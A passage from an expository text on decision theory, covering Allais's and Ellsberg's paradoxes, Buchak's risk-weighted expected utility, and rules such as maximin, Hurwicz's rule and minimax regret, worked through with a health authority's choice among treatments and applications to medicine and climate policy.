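| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

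Most people prefer L1 to L2, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees $1 million.

These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. L1 and L2 pay the same amount on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4. On the other eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Anyone who ignores the tickets that make no difference must therefore choose both L1 and L3, or both L2 and L4. Expected utility gives the same result. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

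0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m),

and preferring L4 to L3 requires the opposite.

Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1. With r(p) = p², a person prefers L1 to L2 if the utility of $5 million is more than 1.21, and L4 to L3 if it is less than 2.99. Someone for whom $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million therefore makes the usual choices. Someone who values every dollar equally would give $5 million a utility of 5 and choose L3 over L4, so this risk function explains the usual choices only if money also has diminishing utility.

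When Savage considered a version of this problem, he first made the usual choices himself. He then laid out the tickets in a table, changed his mind about the pair corresponding to L1 and L2, and concluded that he had corrected an error. The argument for his view is that only one ticket will be drawn. If it is one of tickets 12–100, the choice makes no difference, and if it isn't, the prizes on those tickets are irrelevant.

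Buchak replies that a person has to judge a lottery as a whole before the draw. The one losing ticket in L3 removes the guarantee of a million that L4 offers, whereas L2 offers no guarantee that could be removed. She treats decision theory as a theory of taking the means to one's ends. On her view, besides knowing how likely each outcome is and how much they value it, a person has to decide how far the chance of a very good outcome makes up for the chance of a bad one. The risk function is up to the person, just as utilities are.

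There are also objections to the sure-thing principle that don't concern risk. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that any plausible theory must give up the principle if its advice is not to change as a person makes up their mind what to do.

### What the authority must keep in view

Buchak's defence works well for Allais's lotteries, but other violations of the principle are harder to accept. Suppose there is an even chance that a vaccine will arrive next month, independently of whether C's developers are right, and raise patients' welfare to 10 whichever treatment the authority has chosen. With r(p) = p² and p = 0.6,

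REU(A) = 2 + 0.5² × 8 = 4, and
REU(C) = −4 + 0.8² × 14 = 4.96.

The authority now chooses C, although it would choose A if there were no chance of a vaccine. But its choice matters only if the vaccine does not arrive, and in that case the treatments are the same as before.

Buchak could reply that the vaccine halves the chance of ending at −4, from 40% to 20%, so the authority can reasonably take more risk. The lower chance is a reason to feel better about the situation overall, but it seems a weak reason to give patients C. The authority would also want to switch back to A if it learned that no vaccine was coming, and such reversals can make a person turn down free information.

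Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that background uncertainty is a problem for Buchak's rule even in Allais's lotteries. Philosophers usually describe these lotteries as having only three possible prizes, but the rule properly applies to complete descriptions of everything the person cares about. Someone guaranteed a million still doesn't know how the rest of their life will go. When this uncertainty is included in one natural way, the version of the rule in Buchak's book is risk-seeking in Allais's lotteries, not risk-averse.

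Briggs raises a practical version of this concern. Someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt doesn't know whether it is cursed or whether it comes with a free topping. An expected-utility maximiser can average over the cursed states and the other states separately, then combine the results. Under Buchak's rule, this shortcut isn't always available, because the value of one part of a gamble can depend on what happens in the rest of it.

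Buchak answers that it is available when the person groups together outcomes that are next to each other in rank. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so the shopper can consider the two groups separately. Grouping by topping doesn't work, because each group contains both very good and very bad outcomes. She thinks people naturally group by curse, since the curse matters far more than the topping. But she accepts that her rule makes decisions harder to simplify.

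That drawback is serious for a public authority. Under expected utility, the authority can ignore any event that gives patients the same result whichever action it chooses, but under Buchak's rule it has to consider vaccines, and anything else that could greatly change patients' welfare, before it can compare A with C.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also respond to Allais by counting regret as part of the outcome. Someone who chooses L3 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they gave up a sure million. If "nothing, with regret" is worse than plain "nothing", preferring L4 to L3 and L1 to L2 no longer conflicts with expected utility. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed a general version of this idea, in which the value of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise.

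This method can be used to justify almost any preferences. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. They could claim to be consistent by treating "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes. To prevent this, John Broome adds rules about which differences a rational person may care about. Regret seems to qualify if the person will really feel it. If the authority expects a public inquiry when C fails, for example, it should count the inquiry as part of the outcome.

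Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, uses a more systematic redescription that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. He had already described it in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He assigns utilities to combinations of an outcome and an action, such as "10 as a result of C". The utility of a combination is the utility of getting the outcome for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the risk function and the outcome's rank.

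For C at p = 0.6, with r(p) = p², the factor for the good outcome is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 and for the bad one 0.64/0.4 = 1.6. A welfare of 10 from C therefore counts as 6, and −4 counts as −6.4. The expected utility is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−6.4) = 1.04, the same value Buchak's rule gives. On this account the authority maximises expected utility and still makes every choice Buchak would allow.

Because the formula fixes the factors, it can't be used to excuse just any preference. Buchak had thought that no redescription could be consistent without being empty, and she accepts that Pettigrew has found one. She had also objected that such methods confuse means with ends. Pettigrew answers with an example based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person may reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner themselves than for a firing squad to kill him, so how an outcome happens can be part of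 what they care about.

Her remaining objection is stronger. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 14 to every number in the authority's table should change nothing. C's outcomes become 24 for success and 10 for harm, and Pettigrew's factors turn these into 14.4 and 16. The authority's choices don't change, but harm from C now ranks above success. Numbers whose order depends on an arbitrary zero don't represent how much the authority values the outcomes. Pettigrew's method therefore reproduces Buchak's choices without explaining the authority's caution as a concern about outcomes.

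Pettigrew wants the redescription because he thinks an action's value should be an estimate of how good its outcome will be. Take a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a sure 50. Expected utility puts all three at 50, while Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² puts each bet at 25 and the sure 50 at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared differences between these values and the actual payoffs total 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for Buchak's rule. Buchak replies that a cautious person doesn't regard all errors as equally serious, and that the purpose of decision theory is to rank actions, not to predict their results. This seems right, since the authority needs only to know which treatment to choose. But she concedes that people who follow her rule can't think of themselves as estimating their actions' value in the ordinary sense.

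### Many gambles instead of one

The long-run argument for expected utility has a newer form that is aimed at Buchak's rule. Suppose the authority faces several decisions exactly like this one, for unrelated diseases, and chooses one policy for all of them. With p = 0.6 and r(p) = p², the total values are:

| Number of independent decisions | Always A | Always C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.69 |
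| 3 | 6 | 6.80 |
| 100 | 200 | About 401 |

The authority rejects C for one or two diseases but accepts it for three. Over a hundred decisions, C's successes and failures largely average out, so it is worth about 4.0 per decision, close to its expected welfare of 4.4.

In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) turns this into a dilemma. If rational people evaluate whole courses of action, as many theorists assume, then Buchak's rule leads to approximately the same choices as expected utility. If they may evaluate each choice separately, or group their choices as they like, the rule no longer represents a stable attitude to risk. The same authority would accept or reject C depending on how many decisions it considered together.

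This argument is good for small, unrelated gambles, such as whether to insure a phone, but much weaker for treatment C. C's developers are either right or wrong about how the disease works, so giving C to ten thousand patients is a single gamble. The authority could try to offset it against decisions about other diseases, but these would have to be independent of C and have similarly large stakes. A hundred minor decisions about clinic opening hours would barely reduce the risk.

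The argument also fails against maximin, since the worst result of a hundred Cs is −400. It would not persuade an authority with the exponential utility function either, because the certainty equivalent of a hundred independent Cs is then exactly a hundred times that of one, or about 14.5, while a hundred As are worth 200. Yet a hundred Cs have a more than 99.9% chance of yielding a higher total than a hundred As, so refusing them is much harder to justify than refusing C once.

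### Risk aversion when the odds are only partly known

Risk aversion can settle a choice even when the authority doesn't know p. Suppose the evidence allows any value from 0.2 to 0.6. C's expected welfare ranges from −1.2 to 4.4, so C is worse than A at some probabilities and better at others. With r(p) = p², C's value ranges from −3.44 to 1.04 and is always below A's, so the authority can choose A without deciding which probability is right.

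The authority would also choose A if it knew p exactly, so its choice does not reflect ambiguity aversion. C is also not a known harm, because even with this risk function it is better than doing nothing whenever p is above about 0.53. An authority without A would therefore still have a difficult choice.

If p can be as high as 0.7, C's value at the top of the range is 2.86, and risk aversion no longer settles the choice. A more cautious risk function, such as r(p) = p^2.5, would settle it, because C is then worth only 1.74 at p = 0.7 and A ranks higher across the whole range. But the authority shouldn't adopt that function just to settle this choice. It would also have to reject C if a trial showed that p was exactly 0.7, when C's expected welfare is 5.8 and A's is 2.

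## Choosing with no probabilities at all

Suppose the authority discovers that the trials of C were badly run and provide no useful evidence about p. As far as it knows, C's expected value could then be anywhere from −4 to 10. But it still knows the two states and what each treatment would do in them, and several decision rules need only this information. Most date from around 1950.

| Rule | How it scores an action | A | C | Choice |
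|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst outcome | 2 | −4 | A |
| Maximax | Best outcome | 2 | 10 | C |
| Hurwicz's rule | α × best + (1 − α) × worst | 2 | 14α − 4 | C if α > 3/7 |
| Equal probabilities | Average outcome | 2 | 3 | C |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lowest score wins) | 8 | 6 | C |

All five rules also rank A above B and N, which it dominates.

### The worst outcome

Maximin chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. If w(a, s) is the outcome of action a in state s, then

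Score(a) = the minimum of w(a, s) over all states s.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin for statistical decisions. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes this kind of choice, which tries to avoid disasters, from the usual search for the best action. Maximin makes most sense in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent is trying to bring about the worst outcome. The authority has no such opponent, since C's effect on patients has no influence on whether C's developers are right.

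Maximin requires giving up any gain to avoid a slight loss. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines two people who find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers to pay the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case the other owes a penny. Under maximin, the other person should refuse. Maximin would also require choosing A if C gave patients 1.99 in the unfavourable state and a million in the favourable one.

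The best-known use of maximin is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their position in it, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls thought maximin was reasonable if people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about getting more than maximin guarantees them, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. He did not recommend it for every choice without probabilities.

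The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 with an example about two jobs. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash. Someone following maximin would stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. He thought people in Rawls's original position should assume an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and so choose the principles that give the highest average utility.

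The job example is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but a weaker one to Rawls. The traveller knows roughly how rare crashes are and cares a lot about the better job, so Rawls's conditions don't hold. They hold only partly for the authority. It has no basis for estimating p, but it cares about getting more than 2, since C could help patients five times as much as A. It could accept −4 if the number stands for a few weeks of nausea, but not if it stands for thousands of deaths.

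### The best outcome, and a mixture of the two

Maximax scores each action by its best outcome. A person might use it if only a very good result was worth having, but it has the opposite flaw to maximin because it ignores how bad the other outcomes are. It would rank C above A if C's outcomes were 2.01 and minus a million.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. He intended it, according to M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The person chooses a weight α, between 0 and 1, for the best outcome, and gives the rest of the weight to the worst:

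Score(a) = α × (best outcome of a) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome of a).

This rule is maximin when α = 0 and maximax when α = 1. *Decision-making under ignorance* (Cordone, 2024) suggests finding a person's α by looking for two options they consider equally good. If the authority thinks C is as good as a sure 3, then 14α − 4 = 3, so α is 0.5.

C's score has the same form as its expected utility, with α in place of p, but α is not a probability. It is always the weight on a treatment's best outcome, whichever state that occurs in. With α = 0.7, C scores 5.8, and so would a treatment that reversed it, giving −4 in the favourable state and 10 in the unfavourable one. An expected-utility maximiser could give both treatments that score only by assigning the favourable state a probability of 0.7 when evaluating C and 0.3 when evaluating its reverse.

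Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything except each action's best and worst outcomes. Suppose the authority distinguishes a hundred states. One treatment gives 10 in ninety-nine of them and −4 in the last, and another gives −4 in ninety-nine and 10 in the last. The rule gives both treatments the same score for every α.

### Equal probabilities

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that someone with no reason to think one state more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. The person can then maximise expected utility as usual:

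Score(a) = the sum of w(a, s) over all states, divided by the number of states.

C scores (10 − 4)/2 = 3, so the authority chooses it over A. Unlike the rules above, this one takes every outcome into account.

Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the person divides up the states. Suppose the authority notices that C could damage either the liver or the heart, and lists these as separate states with an outcome of −4 in each. C's average falls to (10 − 4 − 4)/3, or about 0.67, and the authority chooses A. If it splits the favourable state in two instead, C's average rises to 5.33. Savage's two-ball urn raises the same problem.

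Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers counting two states as different if some possible action, whether or not it is available, would have different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states. Schwarz suspects that it would also give terrible advice. Someone who has seen a thousand ravens, all black, can bet on whether the next one will be black. There are more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, so giving each state equal probability would favour betting against black.

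Schwarz prefers a version, based on the philosopher Roger White's work, that gives two states equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. But this is no longer a rule for choosing without probabilities, because people must form probabilities before they can use it. It also might not give the authority even odds. If the authority knows that most new drugs fail, its evidence is not neutral between C's developers being right and being wrong.

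Harsanyi's use of equal probabilities avoids most of this difficulty. A society contains a definite number of people, so an equal chance of being each of them has a clear meaning. There is no similar unit for counting the ways a theory of a disease could be right or wrong.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an action in a state is how much worse it does there than the best available action:

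Regret(a, s) = the maximum of w(b, s) over all available actions b, minus w(a, s).

The rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is only a difference between outcomes, not the feeling that some defenders of expected utility use to explain Allais's choices.

If the authority chooses A and C's developers are right, patients miss out on 8. If it chooses C and they are wrong, patients are 6 worse off than they would have been with A. Minimax regret therefore selects C, which has the smaller maximum regret. Maximin depends only on the worst outcomes, −4 and 2, so it selects A whether C's best outcome is 10 or 10,000. Minimax regret counts a missed benefit in the same way as a harm. Manski describes regret as a measure of how much ignorance of the true state reduces the quality of a decision.

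Minimax regret and equal probabilities always agree when there are two states and two undominated actions, because both rules choose the action with the larger advantage. They can disagree when there are more states. Splitting the unfavourable state into liver damage and heart damage reverses the choice under equal probabilities, but the largest regrets are still 6 and 8, so the choice under minimax regret stays the same.

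Minimax regret depends on which actions are available. Suppose treatment D becomes available, giving −10 in the favourable state and 5 in the unfavourable one.

| Action | Regret, favourable state | Regret, unfavourable state | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0, or 3 with D | 8 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 4, or 7 with D | 11 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 6, or 9 with D | 6 | 9 |
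| N | 10 | 2, or 5 with D | 10 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 0 | – | 20 |

D raises the best available outcome in the unfavourable state from 2 to 5. This increases C's largest regret to 9, while A's stays at 8 because it occurs in the favourable state. The authority switches from C to A, even though it would never choose D.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that under minimax regret, a new action can change how the others rank only if it is better than all of them in some state. Offering another treatment like B therefore could not sway the authority. D, however, is the best treatment if C's developers are wrong, and a defender of minimax regret could say that D shows how much better patients could have done in that case.

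But the authority is not going to use D, and C still does 8 better than A in one state and 6 worse in the other. It is hard to see why D should affect the choice between them. This dependence is also a practical problem, because a company that sold A could change the authority's decision by developing a drug like D. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead uses such dependence as evidence, identifying when a person perceives ambiguity from cases where an unchosen option changes their choice.

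### Milnor's axioms

Cordone gives an example with four options and four states in which every option comes first under at least one of these rules. One way to choose between the rules is to ask which general conditions a good rule should meet. The mathematician John Milnor did this for maximin, Hurwicz's rule, equal probabilities and minimax regret in *Games Against Nature* (1951, full version published in 1954).

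All four rules meet six of Milnor's conditions. They rank every pair of actions, and the rankings are transitive (ordering). Relabelling the actions or states doesn't affect the ranking (symmetry), nor does changing the unit or zero of the utility scale (linearity). An action that is better than another in every state ranks above it (strong domination). A small enough change in the outcomes never reverses a strict preference (continuity). Adding an action leaves the ranking of the others unchanged if there is no state in which the new action is better than all of them (special row adjunction).

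The rules differ on the other four:

| Axiom | Requirement | Rules that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Adding any new action leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Minimax regret |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | Equal probabilities |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every action's outcome in one state changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz's rule |
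| Convexity | If two actions are equally good, a half-and-half mixture is at least as good as either | Hurwicz's rule, if α is above 0 |

Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose that patients would be 10 better off in the unfavourable state whichever treatment they received. A would then give 2 and 12, and C would give 10 and 6. Maximin now chooses C instead of A, although the difference between the treatments in each state is the same as before. Someone who thinks only these differences matter should find this unreasonable. A defender of maximin can reply that patients no longer face a bad outcome in the unfavourable state, so the authority doesn't need to protect them from one.

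Hurwicz's rule violates convexity because it rewards extreme payoffs. If two actions pay 0, 10, 0 and 0, 0, 10 in three states, each scores 10α, but an equal mixture of them pays 0, 5, 5 and scores only 5α.

In *Decision Processes*, a review of the book that contains Milnor's paper, Suppes (1955) reports that none of the four rules has all the desirable properties. Milnor also showed that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular subset of these properties. For example, the equal-probabilities rule is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. Since it violates column duplication, no rule can satisfy all six.

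Puppe and Schlag summarise Milnor's argument for maximin. Symmetry and row adjunction imply that only the collection of an action's possible outcomes matters, not the states in which they occur. With column duplication and strong domination, only the best and worst outcomes matter. Convexity then makes the best irrelevant, so only the worst matters. The argument for minimax regret is similar. Column linearity allows us to subtract the best available outcome in each state from every action's outcome in that state, which turns the table into one of negative regrets. Minimax regret is maximin applied to that table.

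Puppe and Schlag also found that the argument for maximin relies on the same outcomes being possible in every state. A firm might instead expect any profit in a recession to be lower than any profit in a boom. Maximin then compares the firm's plans only by how they do in a recession. But Milnor's axioms equally allow the firm to ignore the recession and compare plans by their worst result in a boom. If the ranges of possible profits overlap, one further axiom is enough to single out maximin again.

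### A shorter impossibility proof

Gustafsson proves a similar conclusion in only a few steps without assuming column linearity, by using the ordinary dominance principle instead of Milnor's weaker one.

1. An action that pays 1 and 2 in two states is exactly as good as one that pays 2 and 1, because they differ only in which state has which outcome.
2. If the person splits the second state in two, the actions pay 1, 2, 2 and 2, 1, 1. If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good.
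3. An action that pays 1, 2, 2 is also as good as one that pays 2, 2, 1, by the same reasoning as in step 1.
4. So 2, 1, 1 is as good as 2, 2, 1. But the second of these is better in the middle state and equal in the others, so it dominates the first.

The proof assumes transitivity and that adding or removing other actions makes no difference. A rule therefore has to violate dominance, transitivity or one of the conditions about symmetry, splitting and added actions. M-Phi shows that if the person keeps the conditions on splitting and symmetry but accepts only a weaker form of dominance, the same steps prove a theorem of Hurwicz's. Under this theorem, two actions with the same best and worst outcomes must be equally good, whatever their middle outcomes.

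Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate dominance in some cases. Maximin, for instance, ranks C equally with a treatment that gives −4 in both states. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next-worst outcomes whenever the worst ones are equal. But its rankings depend on how the person divides the states. It ranks the two actions in step 1 equally, but it ranks 1, 2, 2 above 2, 1, 1 because the second has two bad outcomes.

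Gustafsson concludes that dependence on how states are divided is a problem for every plausible rule, so it is not a good reason to reject equal probabilities in particular. This follows only for someone who thinks the other conditions are more important. Splitting states does not affect minimax regret, and its supporters can reply that they would rather have a rule depend on the available actions, which the authority can at least list. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, weaken transitivity instead, and find that only three rules then satisfy a related set of conditions: a cautious rule, its hopeful counterpart and one that combines the two.

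Schwarz takes such results as evidence that people should never try to choose without probabilities. He thinks people can probably always form at least vague ones. Even if he is right, a vague probability is not a single number, so the authority still needs a rule for choosing with vague probabilities.

### Splitting the patients

Suppose the authority no longer has to choose one treatment for everyone, and can give C to a fraction f of patients and A to the rest. The average outcome is then 2 + 8f in the favourable state and 2 − 6f in the unfavourable one. Regret is 8(1 − f) in the favourable state, where everyone should have received C, and 6f in the unfavourable state, where no one should have. The largest regret is minimised when these two amounts are equal, at f = 4/7. It is then 24/7, or about 3.43, compared with 6 if everyone gets C and 8 if everyone gets A.

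Manski gives a general formula for any two treatments with known lower bounds L and upper bounds U on their average outcomes. When it is unclear which is better, and either could be at any point between its bounds, minimax regret gives treatment C to the fraction

f = (U_C − L_A) / [(U_C − L_A) + (U_A − L_C)].

The hospital records leave the treatment's effect unresolved, but minimizing the largest regret still gives a definite policy. The recovery rate is between 0.42 and 0.82 if everyone is treated and between 0.20 and 0.80 if nobody is. The largest regret is 0.80 − 0.42 = 0.38 for treating everyone and 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62 for treating nobody. If the hospital must do the same for everyone, it should treat them all. If it can split them, it should treat 62%, which reduces the largest regret to about 0.24.

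Of these three rules, only minimax regret splits patients between A and C. Under maximin, everyone would still get A, because giving C to anyone lowers the worst possible outcome. Weighting the possible outcomes equally would mean giving everyone C, because each extra patient on C raises the average outcome.

Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Splitting reduces the authority's bet on C, but it does not average out independent risks, because the same state applies to every patient who receives C. With 4/7 of patients on C, the average outcome in the unfavourable state is −1.43, which is worse than doing nothing. An authority that wanted to rule out an average outcome worse than doing nothing could give C to at most a third of patients.

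Splitting also raises an ethical objection because similar patients would receive different treatments. A lottery would give each of them the same chance of C, although their results could still be very different. A doctor with a single patient cannot split. Tossing a weighted coin would lower the largest expected regret, but the patient would still get either all of C or none of it.

### Surveillance or treatment

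Dominitz and Manski apply minimax regret to Manski's choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, for a doctor who does not know whether the patient is ill. Suppose surveillance gives a welfare of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if they are ill. Aggressive treatment always removes the disease but has side effects, so it gives the same welfare, U, in both cases. If the probability of illness is q, surveillance has an expected welfare of 1 − q, so treatment is better when q is above the threshold 1 − U.

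The doctor knows only that q lies between a lower and an upper limit, with the threshold somewhere in between. Each possible value of q is a state, and the doctor has no probabilities for these states. Surveillance has its largest regret, the upper limit minus the threshold, if q is at the upper limit. Treatment has its largest regret, the threshold minus the lower limit, if q is at the lower limit. Choosing the action whose largest regret is smaller means treating if the midpoint of the interval is above the threshold and choosing surveillance if it is below.

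For example, if U is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. If q is between 0.1 and 0.4, the midpoint is 0.25 and the doctor should treat. If q is between 0.05 and 0.3, the midpoint is 0.175 and the doctor should monitor.

A doctor who considered every value in the interval equally likely and maximised expected welfare would make the same choice. Maximin can lead to a different one. If q is between 0.001 and 0.21, surveillance could have an expected welfare as low as 0.79, so maximin selects treatment. Minimax regret selects surveillance, because it could be worse than treatment by at most 0.01, while treatment could be worse than surveillance by as much as 0.199.

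The midpoint rule relies heavily on the two ends of the interval, even if the doctor included one of them only to be safe. Dominitz and Manski therefore suggest giving each state a degree of membership, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and multiplying the regret in that state by this weight. These weights are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1.

Suppose q could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The largest weighted regret is 0.05 for surveillance and 0.1 for treatment, so the doctor should choose surveillance. Without the weights, the largest regret would be 0.2 for surveillance and 0.1 for treatment, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who cannot give probabilities may not be able to give these weights either, and Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether people find them useful.

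Weighting maximin in the same way does not work. If every outcome is positive, multiplying by a weight of 0 gives an impossible state a score of 0, so that state becomes the worst one for every action.

### Climate policy

In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used minimax regret to compare policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting emissions faster costs more now but reduces later damage, and climate models give different estimates of how much warming a given path of emissions will cause. They assumed that one of six prominent climate models was correct, without saying how likely each was. They then used an economic model to add the cost of cutting emissions to the damage from warming.

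A policy's regret under a climate model is its total cost minus the cost of the best policy for that model. Slow cuts have high regret under models that predict a lot of warming, and fast cuts have high regret under models that predict little. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over the six models is smallest.

Climate scientists more often combine models by averaging their forecasts. A simple average, sometimes called "model democracy", is similar to giving the models equal probabilities and has the same weakness. Several dozen groups run climate models, some in more than one version, and a comparison usually includes models from whichever groups choose to take part. A group that submits two nearly identical versions counts twice in a simple average, whereas the second version would make almost no difference under minimax regret.

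One argument for averaging is that the average forecast has matched the past climate better than individual models typically do. Manski replies that this may follow from algebra alone. Suppose two models predict 2 and 4 degrees of warming and the truth is 5. The average forecast of 3 has a squared error of 4. The models' own squared errors are 9 and 1, so the average forecast does worse than the better model but beats their average error of 5. The squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the average of the models' squared errors, however poor the models are.

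Minimax regret has its own difficulty here, because the result depends on which models are included. Dominitz and Manski accept that nothing justifies assuming one of the six models is correct. A new model that predicted much more warming than the others could push the choice towards faster cuts, because it would greatly increase the largest regret of slow cuts. A planner who found that model barely credible could give it a low degree of membership, but its effect on policy would then depend heavily on the degree chosen.

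## Rules that rank every action when probabilities are partly known

Suppose the trials of C turn out to be sound, so the authority again knows that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7. C's expected welfare is then between −1.2 and 5.8, while A's is 2. Several rules reduce such a range to a single score, so they can rank every action.

| Rule | A | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | 2 | −1.2 | A |
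| Weighted lower and upper values, with weight α on the upper | 2 | 7α − 1.2 | C if α > 0.457 |
| Best guess of p = 0.5, held with confidence ρ, mixed with the worst case | 2 | 4.2ρ − 1.2 | C if ρ > 0.76 |
| Smooth rule, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.7 equally likely | 2 | 1.16 | A |
| Minimax regret over expected values (lowest score wins) | 3.8 | 3.2 | C |

The table takes the welfare numbers as utilities, so any caution comes from the rules themselves.

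### Scores based on the ends of the range

Maximin expected utility chooses the action with the highest lower expected value:

Score(a) = the minimum of EU(a) over all probabilities in the set.

The rule is the same as expected utility if the set contains one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every probability, in which case C scores −4. If the set contains every p between 0.2 and 0.7, C scores −1.2 and the authority chooses A.

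An authority that follows maximin expected utility will never choose an unresolved action over doing nothing. An unresolved action has a negative expected effect under some of the probabilities, so its score is below zero, and doing nothing scores zero. If A did not exist, the authority would leave patients untreated rather than give them C.

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, call this exclusive reliance on the lower value overpessimistic. They prefer to apply Hurwicz's compromise to expected values:

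Score(a) = α × (upper expected value of a) + (1 − α) × (lower expected value of a).

C beats A if α is above 3.2/7, or 0.457, and beats doing nothing if α is above 0.171.

Another compromise, from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann in 1952 and Ellsberg in 1961, uses a best guess. The person gives the expected utility at that guess a weight ρ, which represents their confidence in it, and gives the lower expected value the rest:

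Score(a) = ρ × EU(a) at the best guess + (1 − ρ) × (lower expected value of a).

If the authority's best guess is 0.5, C is worth 3 at that guess, and the authority needs a confidence above 0.76 to choose it. If the best guess is 0.45, the required confidence rises to 0.91. If it is 0.42, the authority does not choose C at any level of confidence. The trials give no reason to prefer one of these guesses over the others, so this rule brings back some of the arbitrariness that a range was meant to avoid.

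Minimax regret can also use expected values. C's largest regret is 2 − (−1.2) = 3.2, at p = 0.2, and A's is 5.8 − 2 = 3.8, at p = 0.7, so the authority chooses C. As in the choice between surveillance and treatment, the choice depends on whether the midpoint of the range, here 0.45, is above the break-even probability of 3/7.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many of these rules became popular because they can explain the choices that Ellsberg described. In one of his examples, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and four bets are available:

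| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Red | 1/3 |
| f₂ | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| f₃ | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| f₄ | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃. No single probability for black can explain both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the payoff on yellow should not affect which bet people prefer.

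Maximin expected utility gives the usual choices. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, the four bets have minimum expected utilities of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The weighted rule also gives the usual choices for any α below 1/2. An authority with an α of 0.48 would therefore avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn and still choose C. An authority that dislikes ambiguity can still choose an unresolved action if the possible gain is large enough.

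Minimax regret does not explain Ellsberg's choices. In each pair, both bets have a largest regret of 1/3 against the other, so the rule ranks them equally. Its choice of C depends on what patients could miss, not on whether the odds are known.

### The smooth rule

All the rules so far depend on the extremes of the set. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses every probability a person considers relevant. The person judges how likely each of these is to be the right one, and then applies an increasing function φ to the expected utilities before averaging them:

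Score(a) = Σ μ(p) × φ(EU(a) at p),

where μ(p) is the weight on p. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility at the average value of p. If φ is concave, low expected utilities count for more, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the authority thinks that p is either 0.2 or 0.7, with equal weight on each, and uses φ(x) = −exp(−x/5). C's expected welfare is −1.2 or 5.8, so

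Score(C) = ½ × (−1.271) + ½ × (−0.313) = −0.792.

A sure 1.16 would have the same score, so the authority chooses A. If it knew that p was 0.45, the average of the two values, C would be worth 2.3 and the authority would choose it, as the third official would.

The same curve has a much weaker effect here than it did on outcomes. As a utility function, it would make C worth −1.25 at a known p of 0.45 by penalising the gap between the outcomes −4 and 10. The smooth rule penalises only the smaller gap between the expected utilities −1.2 and 5.8. With the flatter curve φ(x) = −exp(−x/25), C would be worth 2.06 and would rank above A. As φ becomes more sharply curved, C's value falls towards −1.2, its score under maximin expected utility.

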